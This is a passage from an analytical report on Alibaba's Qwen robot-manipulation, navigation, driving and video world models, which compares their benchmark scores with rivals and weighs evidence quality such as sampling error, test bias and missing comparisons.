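The choice of tasks matters more. Three tasks that π0.5 never completed account for 12 of Qwen-RobotManip's 16 extra successes, while the two models tied on the bowl and towel tasks. If the seven tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, the variation between them would give the average gap a sampling error of about 16 points. Qwen-RobotManip would probably still lead on another seven tasks, but the lead could be much smaller or larger.

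A second set of four tasks changed the conditions, with ten attempts at each.

| Task | What changed | StarVLA | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put named objects in a basket | Clutter, new objects | 0/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Stack the left or right bowl on the other | Clutter, new objects, left-right wording | 0/10 | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| Put a tool on a towel | Clutter, small new objects | 0/10 | 0/10 | 6/10 |
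| Put a banana on a towel | Flashing disco light | 0/10 | 6/10 | 9/10 |
| Total | | 0/40 | 15/40 | 35/40 |

The bowl task is the most informative because the robot has to follow the words "left" and "right" to succeed. The result is consistent with RoboTwin-IF, where Qwen-RobotManip also had a large lead on tasks about where to put things.

Qwen-RobotManip's total of 87.5% is almost the same as its score on the familiar tasks, but the changes may still have lowered its performance. The second set contains only picking, placing and stacking bowls, whereas the first includes a drawer and a precise insertion. To measure the effect of clutter or lighting, the team would have had to run the same tasks with and without those changes.

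The margins were smaller in the trial on the two-armed ARX robot, where the three models learned from only 130 demonstrations of five tasks. In the table, "steps" is the average success over the stages of a task, and "complete" counts attempts that finished the last stage.

| Task | π0.5, steps | Qwen, steps | π0.5, complete | Qwen, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place three pieces of fruit | 53.3% | 56.7% | 2/10 | 3/10 |
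| Put two blocks in a drawer and close it | 25.0% | 37.5% | 2/10 | 3/10 |
| Fold a towel twice | 20.0% | 30.0% | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Hand over and insert a screw | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 40.0% | 53.3% | 1/10 | 3/10 |

Over all five tasks, Qwen-RobotManip completed 12 of 50 attempts, π0.5 completed 6 and StarVLA completed none. The gap of 12 percentage points between Qwen-RobotManip and π0.5 is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could account for it. No model inserted the screw. On the fruit task, the two leading models differed by a single placement of the third piece.

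The Qwen team writes that people who deploy a robot model typically have only a handful of demonstrations from their own workspace, and that a foundation model should be judged by how well it adapts to them. Of Alibaba's tests, the ARX trial is the closest to that situation, but it provides the weakest evidence of a lead over π0.5.

In a final trial, the team combined the 130 ARX demonstrations with 6,000 from the CobotMagic and asked the ARX robot to do four tasks for which it had no ARX demonstrations. Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts, including seven of ten at collecting paper balls in a bucket. Two versions with simpler movement formats succeeded three and five times. This is good evidence that the format helps skills transfer between real robots, but the team didn't test a rival model, so the trial doesn't show how Alibaba compares with other laboratories.

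### How far the home advantage matters

A team that picks the tasks, sets up the rival models and counts the successes can unintentionally favour its own model. It is likely to pick tasks that suit what it has worked on, and it knows the best settings for its own model better than those for its rivals.

The clearest problem in the simulated tests is how the rival models were fine-tuned. GR00T N1.7 averaged 16.6% on RoboTwin-IF after training on the same plain scenes as in Clean2Rand, where it did poorly even when the scenes were unchanged. Its low score may therefore reflect its fine-tuning more than its grasp of language. *CogACT2*, from Microsoft Research Asia and others, lists Clean2Rand results for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that match Alibaba's to the decimal, so its figures are probably copied and don't independently confirm Alibaba's.

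The person who puts the objects back can also bias tests on physical robots. RoboChallenge's organisers found that this alone could swing a success rate from 0% to 100%. The Qwen team doesn't say how its testers placed the objects or whether they knew which model was running. RoboChallenge's ALOHA tasks provide a rough outside check. Qwen-RobotManip led π0.5 there too, but by 19 points rather than the 46 in the Qwen team's own tests. The tasks and the preparation of π0.5 differed, so comparing the two gaps doesn't measure the bias directly.

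The Qwen team's defence is that the established tests no longer separate good models from mediocre ones, and somebody has to write better ones. Independent results support this. The *CogACT2* team built its own instruction test, RoboTwin-Instr, with 23 tasks and 460 attempts per model. Seven models have scores on both this test and ordinary RoboTwin:

| Model | Ordinary RoboTwin | RoboTwin-Instr |
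|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 87.6% | 31.6% |
| Motus | 87.8% | 53.1% |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5 | 90.5% | 38.9% |
| VLAct | 91.7% | 57.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 51.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 92.2% | 56.3% |
| CogACT2 | 95.3% | 61.2% |

The models' scores are within eight points of each other on the ordinary RoboTwin test but span almost 30 points on the new instruction test, which clearly measures something the ordinary test doesn't. No model reached 15% on tasks about the order in which to stack objects.

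The reasons for new tests are therefore strong, but Alibaba doesn't have to run them itself. The objection to Alibaba running its own tests is strongest for the trials on physical robots, which nobody else can repeat exactly. In the simulated tests, software decides whether an attempt succeeds, so outsiders could check most of the work if Alibaba published the code and models.

The team may also have known the simulator well. Zhixuan Liang, a core contributor to Qwen-RobotManip, shares a name with one of the researchers who introduced the original benchmark in *RoboTwin* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). If they are the same person, that knowledge would have helped the team both to build sound tests and to tune a model for them.

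### Whether other laboratories have used the tests

As of late November 2026, no outside laboratory appears to have published a score on Alibaba's RoboTwin-IF or RoboTwin-XE. This may be partly because the Qwen-RobotManip repository held little besides documents in late July.

Other teams have taken up the idea and written their own versions. The *CogACT2* team says that Alibaba's work partly inspired its RoboTwin-Instr benchmark. The paper quotes Qwen-RobotManip's published scores on LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin but gives no RoboTwin-Instr score for it, which would have required running the model. *UniWAM* (2026) has a picking task with eight objects on the table instead of Alibaba's four, and *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes eleven overlapping tasks on a physical robot.

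*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark called RoboTwin-IF. It was built independently on the same simulator, so scores on the two tests are not comparable. This version is stricter in one respect, because each of its 50 test scenes comes with two instructions and both attempts start from exactly the same state, so a model that always does the same thing can pass at most one. It also records whether the robot touched the right object, which helps to distinguish a wrong choice from a failed grasp.

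Tests of transfer between robots show the same pattern. *PointPilot* (2026) moves models from an ALOHA robot to ARX and Piper arms on eight RoboTwin tasks selected for the paper. X-VLA, a rival that Alibaba left out of RoboTwin-XE, grabbed a roller in all 100 attempts on the original robot, in 79 on the ARX and in 21 on the Piper. The paper's new model, also called PointPilot, succeeded in 98, 85 and 79. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) introduces RoboCasa-X, a benchmark set in simulated kitchens. Each model gets 50 demonstrations on the new robot, so the benchmark doesn't test zero-shot transfer.

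The makers of these tests tend to do well on them. CogACT2 came first on RoboTwin-Instr by 3.7 points, only slightly more than the sampling error of the difference.

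## Navigation, tracking and driving tests

The benchmarks for Qwen-RobotNav all predate the model, and in most of them software checks whether an attempt succeeded. This avoids some of the problems with Alibaba's own manipulation tests. But rivals often differ in their cameras, other sensors and training data, and on two benchmarks Alibaba's headline score omits something important.

### How the model chooses a path

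Qwen-RobotNav consists of Qwen3-VL, an existing Qwen model for images and text, and a small output network. Its input is pictures taken at several moments by one or more cameras, with text labels such as "Time step 0" and "Front View". Another line of text specifies whether it is steering a robot or a car. The output network converts Qwen3-VL's final list of numbers into the eight points of the path. The robot starts along this path, then takes new pictures and plans again, about five times a second on the robot dog the Qwen team used.

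The pictures soon pile up. After 50 steps, a robot with four cameras has 200 of them, too many to process in full. A token budget, normally between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, limits the total, and the software shrinks each picture to fit its share. Recent pictures get larger shares. If the software keeps *T* moments, numbered from 0 for the oldest to *T* − 1 for the newest, the weight of moment *t* is

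*w*(*t*) = exp( γ*t* / (*T* − 1) )

where γ is a setting called the decay. With a decay of 2 and five moments, the weights are 1, 1.6, 2.7, 4.5 and 7.4. The newest moment therefore counts about 7.4 times as much as the oldest. Every picture first gets a small minimum number of tokens. Of the rest, the newest moment gets about 43% and the oldest 6%, unless a picture reaches its maximum size. The software also weights the cameras, typically giving the front one twice as much as each side camera and four times as much as the rear one.

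The Qwen team varied these settings at random during training, so users can change them later without retraining the model. This is useful because a robot following a person mainly needs recent pictures, while a robot following long directions may have to remember a doorway it passed a minute ago.

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* credits this adjustable memory for the model's good results, but the evidence is weak. On 500 test routes, increasing the token budget from 2,048 to 4,608 raised the success rate from 70.8% to 74.6%, a gain of less than 1.5 times its sampling error. The team varied the decay between 0.5 and 3.5 but did not test equal weights or a rival's fixed method.

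The model comes in versions with two, four and eight billion parameters (2B, 4B and 8B). Most published results are for the 4B and 8B versions, and Alibaba's headline score on each test is the better of the two.

### The main rivals

The main general rivals are NavFoM and ABot-N0, which, like Qwen-RobotNav, each handle several kinds of navigation with a single model. NavFoM samples pictures evenly from the whole trip, while ABot-N0 keeps only the most recent ones. ABot-N0 comes from a laboratory at Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, and NavFoM's first author, Jiazhao Zhang, is a project lead on Alibaba's Qwen-RobotNav.

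Alibaba's navigation tables include no models from Google DeepMind or Physical Intelligence, perhaps partly because those companies concentrate on handling objects. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), a paper on another general robot model, lists navigation as a capability of Physical Intelligence's π models but as absent or not clearly demonstrated in DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6.

The tests include work from Nvidia, but not its GR00T models. Nvidia researchers co-wrote several of the driving planners and NaVILA, which follows spoken-style directions. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 beat Qwen-RobotNav by a wide margin in a simulator.

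### Following directions

In R2R and RxR, a simulated robot moves through a scan of a real building and follows written directions, such as to go through a door on the right and wait just past a doormat. RxR has longer routes, and its directions mention more landmarks. An attempt succeeds if the robot stops within three metres of the goal, according to *GroundingVLN* (2026), a paper on another navigation model.

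A second measure, SPL (success weighted by path length), also takes detours into account. It is the average over all attempts of

*S* × *L* / max(*P*, *L*)

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *L* is the length of the shortest path and *P* is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that walks 16 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.625 for that attempt.

| Model | Cameras | R2R success | R2R SPL | RxR success | RxR SPL |
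|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVILA | One | 54.0% | 49.0 | 49.3% | 44.0 |
| InternVLA-N1 | One | 58.2% | 54.0 | 53.5% | 46.1 |
| DualVLN | One | 64.3% | 58.5 | 61.4% | 51.8 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | One | 66.9% | 60.5 | 71.3% | 61.5 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | One | 65.7% | 59.6 | 73.4% | 63.5 |
| NavFoM | Several | 61.7% | 55.3 | 64.4% | 56.2 |
| ABot-N0 | Several | 66.4% | 63.9 | 69.3% | 60.0 |
| AstraNav-World | Several | 67.9% | 65.4 | 72.9% | 61.5 |
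| OmniNav | Several | 69.5% | 66.1 | 73.6% | 62.0 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | Several | 69.5% | 63.6 | 75.2% | 65.0 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | Several | 72.1% | 66.6 | 76.5% | 65.7 |

With several cameras, the 8B model ranks first on both tests. The Qwen team emphasises the model's leads over NavFoM and ABot-N0, which are 10.4 and 5.7 points on R2R, but its lead over OmniNav there is only 2.6 points. R2R has about 1,800 test routes, so that lead is about 1.7 times its sampling error. The 4B model only ties with OmniNav on R2R and takes less direct routes.

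Stopping in the right place is still a weakness. On R2R, the 8B model came within three metres of the goal at some point on 78.5% of routes but stopped there on only 72.1%.

The single-camera comparison leaves out CorrectNav, an earlier model that did better than DualVLN. *ABot-N1* (2026), the paper on ABot-N0's successor, lists CorrectNav at 65.1% on R2R and 69.3% on RxR. The 4B model leads CorrectNav by 1.8 points on R2R, compared with 2.6 over DualVLN, but CorrectNav has the higher SPL, 62.3 against 60.5. On RxR, the 8B model leads CorrectNav by about four points.

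None of the models in the table gets a map of the building. Grouping them by number of cameras makes the comparison fairer, but their training data differs a great deal. Qwen-RobotNav's 4.14 million RxR training samples come from only about 20,000 recorded routes. The Qwen team produced many of the samples by rewording the directions and using an image model to make the simulated pictures look more like photographs. *ABot-N1* notes that Qwen-RobotNav trained on much more RxR data than ABot-N1 did. When the Qwen team varied the amount of training data, long-route tasks such as RxR gained the most from more data. The RxR lead may therefore owe as much to data as to the model's design.

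Several teams have published new scores since June:

| Model | Published | Cameras and sensors | R2R success | RxR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | June | Four cameras | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| ABot-N1 | July | Three cameras | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| RepresentNav | October | Four cameras | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| HoloNav-0 | November | All-round cameras with depth | 71.6% | 69.2% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present RepresentNav in *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) present HoloNav-0 in *HoloNav-0*. These two papers and *ABot-N1* compare their multi-camera results only with Qwen's 4B model, which scored 69.5% on R2R. *ABot-N1* and the RepresentNav paper also claim a new best result on R2R, but Qwen's 8B model had already scored higher in June. The RepresentNav team says it chose the 4B model for comparison because RepresentNav is built on a model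 of the same size. On R2R, the 8B model and the three newer models differ by at most 1.2 points, which is within sampling error.

HoloNav-0 can use other models for some tasks, including checking whether the robot has reached its target. When Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for this check, the R2R success rate rose from 70.5% to 72.2%, level with Qwen's 8B model.

TAMP-Nav, described in *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), scored lower, with 66.2% on R2R and 65.7% on RxR. But it was trained on about 700,000 samples, while Qwen-RobotNav used 5.63 million for following directions.

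Two further tests simulate the robot's body. On VLNVerse, which Qwen project lead Gengze Zhou helped to create, the 8B model followed detailed directions in 63.8% of attempts, against 51.6% for NavFoM. RepresentNav later reached 83.8%, but it had trained on half a million VLNVerse samples, while the Qwen team lists none in its training data. On VLN-PE, Qwen's 8B model succeeded in 65.5% of attempts and InternVLA-N1 in 60.4%. But Qwen's robot fell over in about 4% of attempts, roughly nine times as often as InternVLA-N1's.

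The Qwen team's trials on physical robots were demonstrations, and the team reported no success rates for them. In one, a robot dog in an unfamiliar exhibition hall followed directions to a room 22 metres away, then walked backwards to its starting point on command.

### Searching for objects

In HM3Dv2 object search, the robot has to find a given kind of object in a scanned building, without any directions.

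| Model | Benchmark version | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 1 | 52.5% | 30.4 |
| WMNav | 1 | 58.1% | 31.2 |
| CogNav | 1 | 72.5% | 26.2 |
| Uni-NaVid | 1 | 73.7% | 37.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 2 | 75.6% | 30.6 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 2 | 71.2% | 33.0 |

Alibaba's 75.6% is the highest score in the table, but the rivals' scores all come from the older version of the test. Version 2 draws on 216 scenes instead of 120 and has revised object labels. The Qwen team says it is harder, which would make the result more impressive, but did not run any rival on it. The 75.6% also came from the smaller model, and the 8B version scored below both CogNav and Uni-NaVid.

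The comparison favours the rivals on input data, because VLFM, WMNav and CogNav use depth sensors or a record of the robot's own movement, while Qwen-RobotNav uses only ordinary colour images.

Qwen-RobotNav takes long routes to find objects. The average efficiency of successful searches (SPL divided by the success rate) is 40% for the 4B model and 50% for Uni-NaVid. The Qwen team attributes the same weakness on a related test to its training routes, which go down corridors and back out of dead ends, teaching the model to search thoroughly rather than quickly.

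NavFoM and ABot-N0 are missing from this table but appear in a related test, HM3D-OVON, which uses a much wider range of object names. The HM3D-OVON columns show success for names in the benchmark's training data, synonyms of those names, and new kinds of object.

| Model | Familiar names | Synonyms | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavFoM | 40.1% | 45.4% | 45.2% |
| ABot-N0 | 55.3% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
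| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 57.7% | 60.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 56.1% | 57.8% | 51.2% |

Here Qwen is first in two columns and just behind ABot-N0 in the third. The result is better than the margins suggest, because Qwen used one forward-facing camera while ABot-N0 had views in all directions. However, ABot-N0 takes much shorter routes, with an SPL of 30.5 on new objects against 20.9 for Qwen's 4B model.

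Newer models have passed Qwen on both tests. Li and colleagues list the single-camera model LightNav-0 at 77.2% on HM3Dv2, with an SPL of 41.5. Their own HoloNav-0 scored 75.2%, level with Qwen, but its SPL of 45.6 was one and a half times Qwen's. HoloNav-0 also beat both Qwen models on HM3D-OVON, scoring 60.4% on familiar names and 56.7% on new objects.

*LightNav-0* (2026) claims the best single-camera success rate in all ten settings it tested. But Li and colleagues list the model's HM3D-OVON scores as 55.3%, 54.6% and 47.0%, all lower than those of Qwen's single-camera 4B model.

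### Following a person

In EVT-Bench, the robot must follow a person described in the instruction, for example by shirt colour. Zhang, the Qwen project lead, co-wrote the paper that introduced the benchmark. The tracking rate is the share of time steps in which the robot tracks the person successfully. To count towards the success rate, an attempt must end with the robot one to three metres behind the person and facing them, according to *LightNav-0*.

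| Model | Success | Tracking rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA | 85.1% | 78.6% | 1.65% |
| NavFoM | 85.0% | 80.5% | Not given |
| TrackVLA++ | 86.0% | 81.0% | 2.10% |
| ABot-N0 | 86.9% | 87.6% | 8.54% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 77.4% | 90.0% | 6.40% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 78.6% | 89.7% | 5.70% |

Alibaba's headline figure is the 90.0% tracking rate, the highest in June. Both Qwen models trail all four of these rivals on success by 6 to 10 points. The Qwen models also collide with things more often than the two specialised trackers, TrackVLA and TrackVLA++, but less often than ABot-N0.

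The Qwen team suggests that its model may be cautious about "declaring episode success", but *LightNav-0* reports that the simulator ends the attempt and checks where the robot is, without the robot declaring anything. More likely, Qwen's robot often keeps the person in view but finishes at the wrong distance or angle, or has a collision. The team also describes ABot-N0 as specifically optimised for tracking, although it is a general navigation model like Qwen's own.

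In July, ABot-N1 came close to Qwen-RobotNav's leading tracking rate, reaching 89.8% with a success rate of 90.1%, using several cameras. RepresentNav overtook Qwen-RobotNav in October with a tracking rate of 92.7%, a success rate of 87.1% and fewer collisions, using one camera.

All these scores are for the easiest part of EVT-Bench, where nobody else resembles the target. Qwen-RobotNav trained on about 1.5 million samples from that part, and the Qwen team gives no results for the harder parts. With similar-looking people nearby, RepresentNav's tracking rate fell to 85.5% and its success rate to 68.3%.

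### Driving

NAVSIM tests a car's planning on scenes from recorded drives. The model sees the camera pictures and plans a path once. Software then works out what would happen over the next four seconds if the car took that path while other road users moved as they did in the recording. The resulting score, PDMS, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable surface. TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision, EP how much progress it makes, and C how comfortable the ride is. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a path that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is. The recorded human drivers got full marks on NC, DAC and TTC, 87.5 for progress and 99.9 for comfort:

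(5 × 100 + 5 × 87.5 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8

The software applies the formula to each scene before averaging, so putting a model's average marks into it gives only an approximate result.

| Model | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 94.8 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B, with the car's recent path | 91.4 |
| ReflectDrive | 91.1 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B, with the car's recent path | 90.9 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.8 |
| GoalFlow, with laser scanner | 90.3 |
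| AutoVLA | 89.1 |
| Hydra-MDP++ | 86.6 |
| NavFoM | 84.3 |
| Qwen-RobotNav, 4B or 8B, without the recent path | 79.5 |
| Simple network using only the car's own motion | 65.6 |

The 4B model beats ReflectDrive by only 0.3 points, and the 8B model scores just below it. The Qwen team gave both models an extra input, the car's exact path over the previous three frames, which reveals its speed and whether it is already turning. Without that path, both scored 79.5, lower than every rival in Alibaba's full table that used cameras or laser scanners.

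A real car records its own movement, so its recent path is a reasonable input. But the Qwen team does not say which rivals had the same information, and a difference of more than 11 points is far larger than the gaps between the leading models. The result shows that Qwen-RobotNav can plan well when it knows the recent path, but not that it is better than ReflectDrive or ReCogDrive.

Qwen-RobotNav's training data also helps, because about 3.1 million of its samples come from OpenScene, the driving dataset that NAVSIM takes its scenes from.

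AlpaSim, an Nvidia simulator, is a harder test for Qwen because the team did not train the model on its scenes, and because the car has to keep planning while dealing with the consequences of its earlier decisions. The results cover 920 scenarios and count a close encounter only if the car was at fault.

| Model | Close encounters | Left the road | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1-10B (Nvidia) | 4% | 16% | 0.72 |
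| Alpamayo-R1-0.5B (Nvidia) | 9% | 19% | 0.35 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 22% | 27% | 0.17 |
| Qwen-RobotNav-4B | 22% | 34% | 0.15 |

Even Nvidia's half-billion-parameter model scored twice as high as Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison favours Nvidia, whose models were designed for this setting, according to the Qwen team. Still, a car that leaves the road in more than a quarter of scenarios is far from safe, and the score of 91.4 on NAVSIM does not reflect this.

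### Answering questions about a building

In HM-EQA, MT-EQA and EXPRESS-Bench, a robot explores a building to answer a question about it. Qwen-RobotNav only steers the robot, while a more general Qwen model plans the search, as in Alibaba's green-umbrella example. In these tests the planner is Qwen3.6-Plus, which breaks the question into smaller goals, such as searching the kitchen for a mug, and chooses a navigation mode and memory settings for each.

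After each stage, the planner receives a short written record of where the robot went and what it saw, with references to saved pictures. It records which rooms the robot has searched and can call other tools to detect objects. A correct answer therefore depends on both the planner's reasoning and the robot reaching the right place.

HM-EQA and MT-EQA measure the share of correct answers, while EXPRESS-Bench uses a language model to grade answers. Step counts are normalised, and lower is better.

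| System | HM-EQA | Steps | MT-EQA | Steps | EXPRESS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-EQA | 58.4% | 0.52 | 36.2% | 0.64 | – |
| Memory-EQA | 61.4% | 0.40 | 43.1% | 0.41 | – |
| Graph-EQA | 63.5% | 0.20 | 45.6% | 0.45 | – |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2% | 0.65 | 50.5% | 0.52 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 74.1% | 0.17 | 52.1% | 0.22 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus with Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 76.7% | 0.15 | 54.4% | 0.19 | 79.3 |

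Qwen's system is first on all three. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* gives improvements of 10.8% on HM-EQA and 15.4% on EXPRESS-Bench. These are relative to FAST-EQA's scores and amount to 7.5 and 10.6 points. The report's figure of "77% fewer navigation steps" is also relative to FAST-EQA, which used the most steps on HM-EQA. The reduction is 25% compared with Graph-EQA, which used the fewest steps of any rival on that benchmark.

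The last two rows of the table show the only experiment that separates the planner's effect from the navigation model's. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen3.6-Plus, with the same navigation model, added 2.6 points on HM-EQA, 2.3 on MT-EQA and 1.6 on EXPRESS-Bench. The MT-EQA gain is more than half of the system's 3.9-point lead over FAST-EQA. The newer planner also reduced the number of steps, so the system's efficiency is not due to Qwen-RobotNav alone.

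With the older planner, the system still beat FAST-EQA on all three tests, but this does not isolate the navigation model's contribution either, because the two systems differ in planner, memory and tools as well as in how they move around. To measure what Qwen-RobotNav adds, the team would have had to keep Qwen3.6-Plus and its tools and replace only the navigation model, for example with NavFoM, and it reports no such test.

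## Tests of the video-predicting world model

Qwen-RobotWorld doesn't control a robot, so its four benchmarks score the videos it generates. On WorldModelBench and PBench, it came first only among open models, and by tiny margins. Outside studies suggest that a high video score is weak evidence that a world model will help a robot perform tasks.

### From an instruction to a video

*Qwen-RobotWorld*, the Alibaba Cloud blog post that introduced the model, presents it as a way to avoid choosing between general video generators, which have learned how the world looks but handle the physics of robot work poorly, and specialised models, which work only in the setting they were built for.

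Suppose a user supplies a picture of a table and asks for a red cup to be put on the shelf. Qwen2.5-VL, an existing seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for images and text, turns the instruction into lists of numbers. Training left its parameters unchanged. A small second network compresses the picture into a grid of numbers. The main network, a diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters, then refines random numbers into compressed video frames, and the small network expands those frames into pictures.

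The Qwen team trained the main network by flow matching, as it did Qwen-RobotManip, but this network outputs video instead of movements. Each of its 60 layers processes the instruction and the video with separate parameters but exchanges information between them. The software adds no noise to the starting picture, so the video begins from the scene the user supplies.

The model takes actions only as language, so the team could train it on robots, cars and human hands without a separate control format for each. According to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report*, the training data has about 8.6 million video-text pairs. Of these, 70% show robots, hands, vehicles or indoor navigation, and the rest are general video. An AI model wrote a long and a short caption for each specialised clip, covering the viewpoint, the robot and its movement. Training used both equally often so that the model could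 follow detailed directions as well as brief commands.

Each of the three uses that the Qwen team proposes needs something more than a convincing video:

- To make training data, another model has to work out which robot movements would produce the video, because the video itself contains no joint angles.
- To test a robot's control software, the world model has to respond to the exact movements the software outputs. A sentence such as "lift the cup" does not distinguish a grip that is centred from one that is a centimetre off.
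- To plan, a system has to turn the predicted video into movements and keep correcting them as the robot works.

The team writes that all three uses require further adaptation. Its experiments include no test of any of them.

### Four sets of scores

All the scores in this table come from the Qwen team and are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Maker or type | EWMBench | DreamGen Bench | WorldModelBench | PBench |
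|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotWorld | Alibaba | 4.60 | 4.952 | 8.99 | 0.804 |
| Veo 3 | Google DeepMind, closed | 3.49 | – | 9.25 | 0.827 |
| Wan 2.6 | Alibaba, closed | 3.22 | – | 9.27 | 0.778 |
| Kling 2.6 | Kuaishou, closed | 3.85 | – | 8.55 | 0.821 |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI, closed | 3.89 | – | 8.93 | 0.805 |
| LTX-2 | Lightricks, general video | 3.01 | – | 7.61 | 0.796 |
| Cosmos | Nvidia, for robots and vehicles | 3.29 | 4.129 | 8.94 | 0.802 |
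| LVP | Robot video model | 4.05 | 4.758 | 8.67 | 0.792 |
| GigaWorld | Robot video model | 3.56 | 4.216 | 7.31 | 0.794 |
| WoW | Robot video model | 3.52 | 4.728 | 7.91 | 0.774 |
| Vidar | Robot video model | 3.30 | 3.341 | 7.01 | 0.768 |

The Google model is Veo 3, although outside researchers had already tested its successor, Veo 3.1, in February 2026. The tables list Cosmos without a version number. The team's sample videos compare Qwen-RobotWorld with Cosmos 2.5, and the team used a fine-tuned Cosmos for DreamGen Bench.

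### EWMBench

EWMBench has only 21 test cases, spread over seven robot tasks. Software compares each generated video with a recording of a real robot doing the same task. The total is the sum of eight scores: one for how steady the scene stays, three for motion, and four for meaning and variety.

| Model | Scene | HSD | nDTW | Dyn | Meaning and variety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotWorld | 0.914 | 0.566 | 0.671 | 0.343 | 2.103 | 4.60 |
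| LVP | 0.880 | 0.425 | 0.623 | 0.043 | 2.079 | 4.05 |
| Sora 2 | 0.853 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.349 | 2.135 | 3.89 |
| Veo 3 | 0.842 | 0.213 | 0.161 | 0.193 | 2.080 | 3.49 |
| Cosmos | 0.796 | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.205 | 1.782 | 3.29 |

The motion score nDTW stands for normalised dynamic time warping. Software first finds the robot arm in every frame, which gives one path for the real video and one for the generated video. It then pairs up positions on the two paths. It may pair one position with several on the other path, but it can't go backwards. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between real position *i* and generated position *j*, the lowest total distance up to that pair is

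*D*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*i*, *j*) + min{ *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1), *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) }

Suppose the real gripper moves through positions 0, 20, 40, 60 and 60, measured in pixels, and the generated gripper starts one frame late, at 0, 0, 20, 40 and 60. The two are 20 pixels apart in three of the five frames. Time warping pairs the first real position with both of the generated zeros, which brings the total distance to zero. If the generated gripper stopped at 40 instead, the last two real positions would each be 20 pixels from the generated position they are paired with, for a total of 40. A delay like this therefore adds nothing to the distance, but a movement that falls short does. Normalising adjusts for the length of the path, and the final score is higher when the paths are closer.

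HSD, the score that the Qwen team emphasises, is based on the Hausdorff distance. For every position on one path, the software finds the nearest position on the other, and the largest of these gaps is the distance. In the example where the gripper stops short, the distance is 20 pixels. Unlike time warping, the Hausdorff distance ignores the order of the positions, so a gripper that followed the right path backwards would have a distance of zero. Qwen-RobotWorld's HSD score is a third higher than that of LVP, the runner-up.

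More than half of Qwen-RobotWorld's overall lead over LVP comes from a different motion score, Dyn. LVP did exceptionally badly on it, and Sora 2 slightly beat Qwen-RobotWorld. The leading models differ little on the four scores for meaning and variety. The test is also so small that LVP's 0.952 for logical order, compared with Qwen-RobotWorld's perfect 1, corresponds to one failure in 21 videos.

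Comparing a video with a single recording has another drawback. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldPhy* that a robot can often carry out the same instruction in several reasonable ways, so a path that differs from the recording isn't necessarily wrong. Such a comparison favors models that have seen similar recordings. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot created EWMBench, and Qwen-RobotWorld trained on AgiBot World, the company's collection of robot recordings. General video models such as Veo and Sora may have seen much less of how these robots usually move.

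### DreamGen Bench

Nvidia's DreamGen Bench uses videos of a humanoid robot called GR1. It has three parts: one changes the surroundings, another the objects and the third the behaviour. Each part has one score for following the instruction and one for obeying physics, and the total is the sum of all six.

| Model | Instruction, average | Physics, average | Total of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
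| Qwen-RobotWorld | 0.834 | 0.816 | 4.952 |
| LVP | 0.830 | 0.756 | 4.758 |
| WoW | 0.790 | 0.786 | 4.728 |
| GigaWorld | 0.890 | 0.516 | 4.216 |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned | 0.665 | 0.711 | 4.129 |
| Vidar | 0.675 | 0.439 | 3.341 |

Qwen-RobotWorld came first of six models on DreamGen because it did well at both following instructions and obeying physical laws. GigaWorld followed instructions better but broke physical laws far more often. On new behaviours, both LVP and GigaWorld followed instructions better than Qwen-RobotWorld. The ranking leaves out Veo, Sora, Kling and Wan because the Qwen team reports no DreamGen results for them.

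Qwen2.5-VL both interprets instructions for Qwen-RobotWorld and grades instruction following on this benchmark. If it misinterprets an instruction, Qwen-RobotWorld could generate the wrong action and still get a good score. The results show no obvious bias towards Qwen-RobotWorld, since GigaWorld has the higher instruction score, but grading with a different model would be a useful check.

### WorldModelBench

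WorldModelBench has 350 cases in seven areas, only one of which is robotics. A video can earn up to three points for following the instruction, two for common sense (clear pictures and steady motion), and five for avoiding physical errors such as objects passing through each other.

| Model | Instruction (of 3) | Common sense (of 2) | Physics (of 5) | Total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 | 2.50 | 1.94 | 4.83 | 9.27 |
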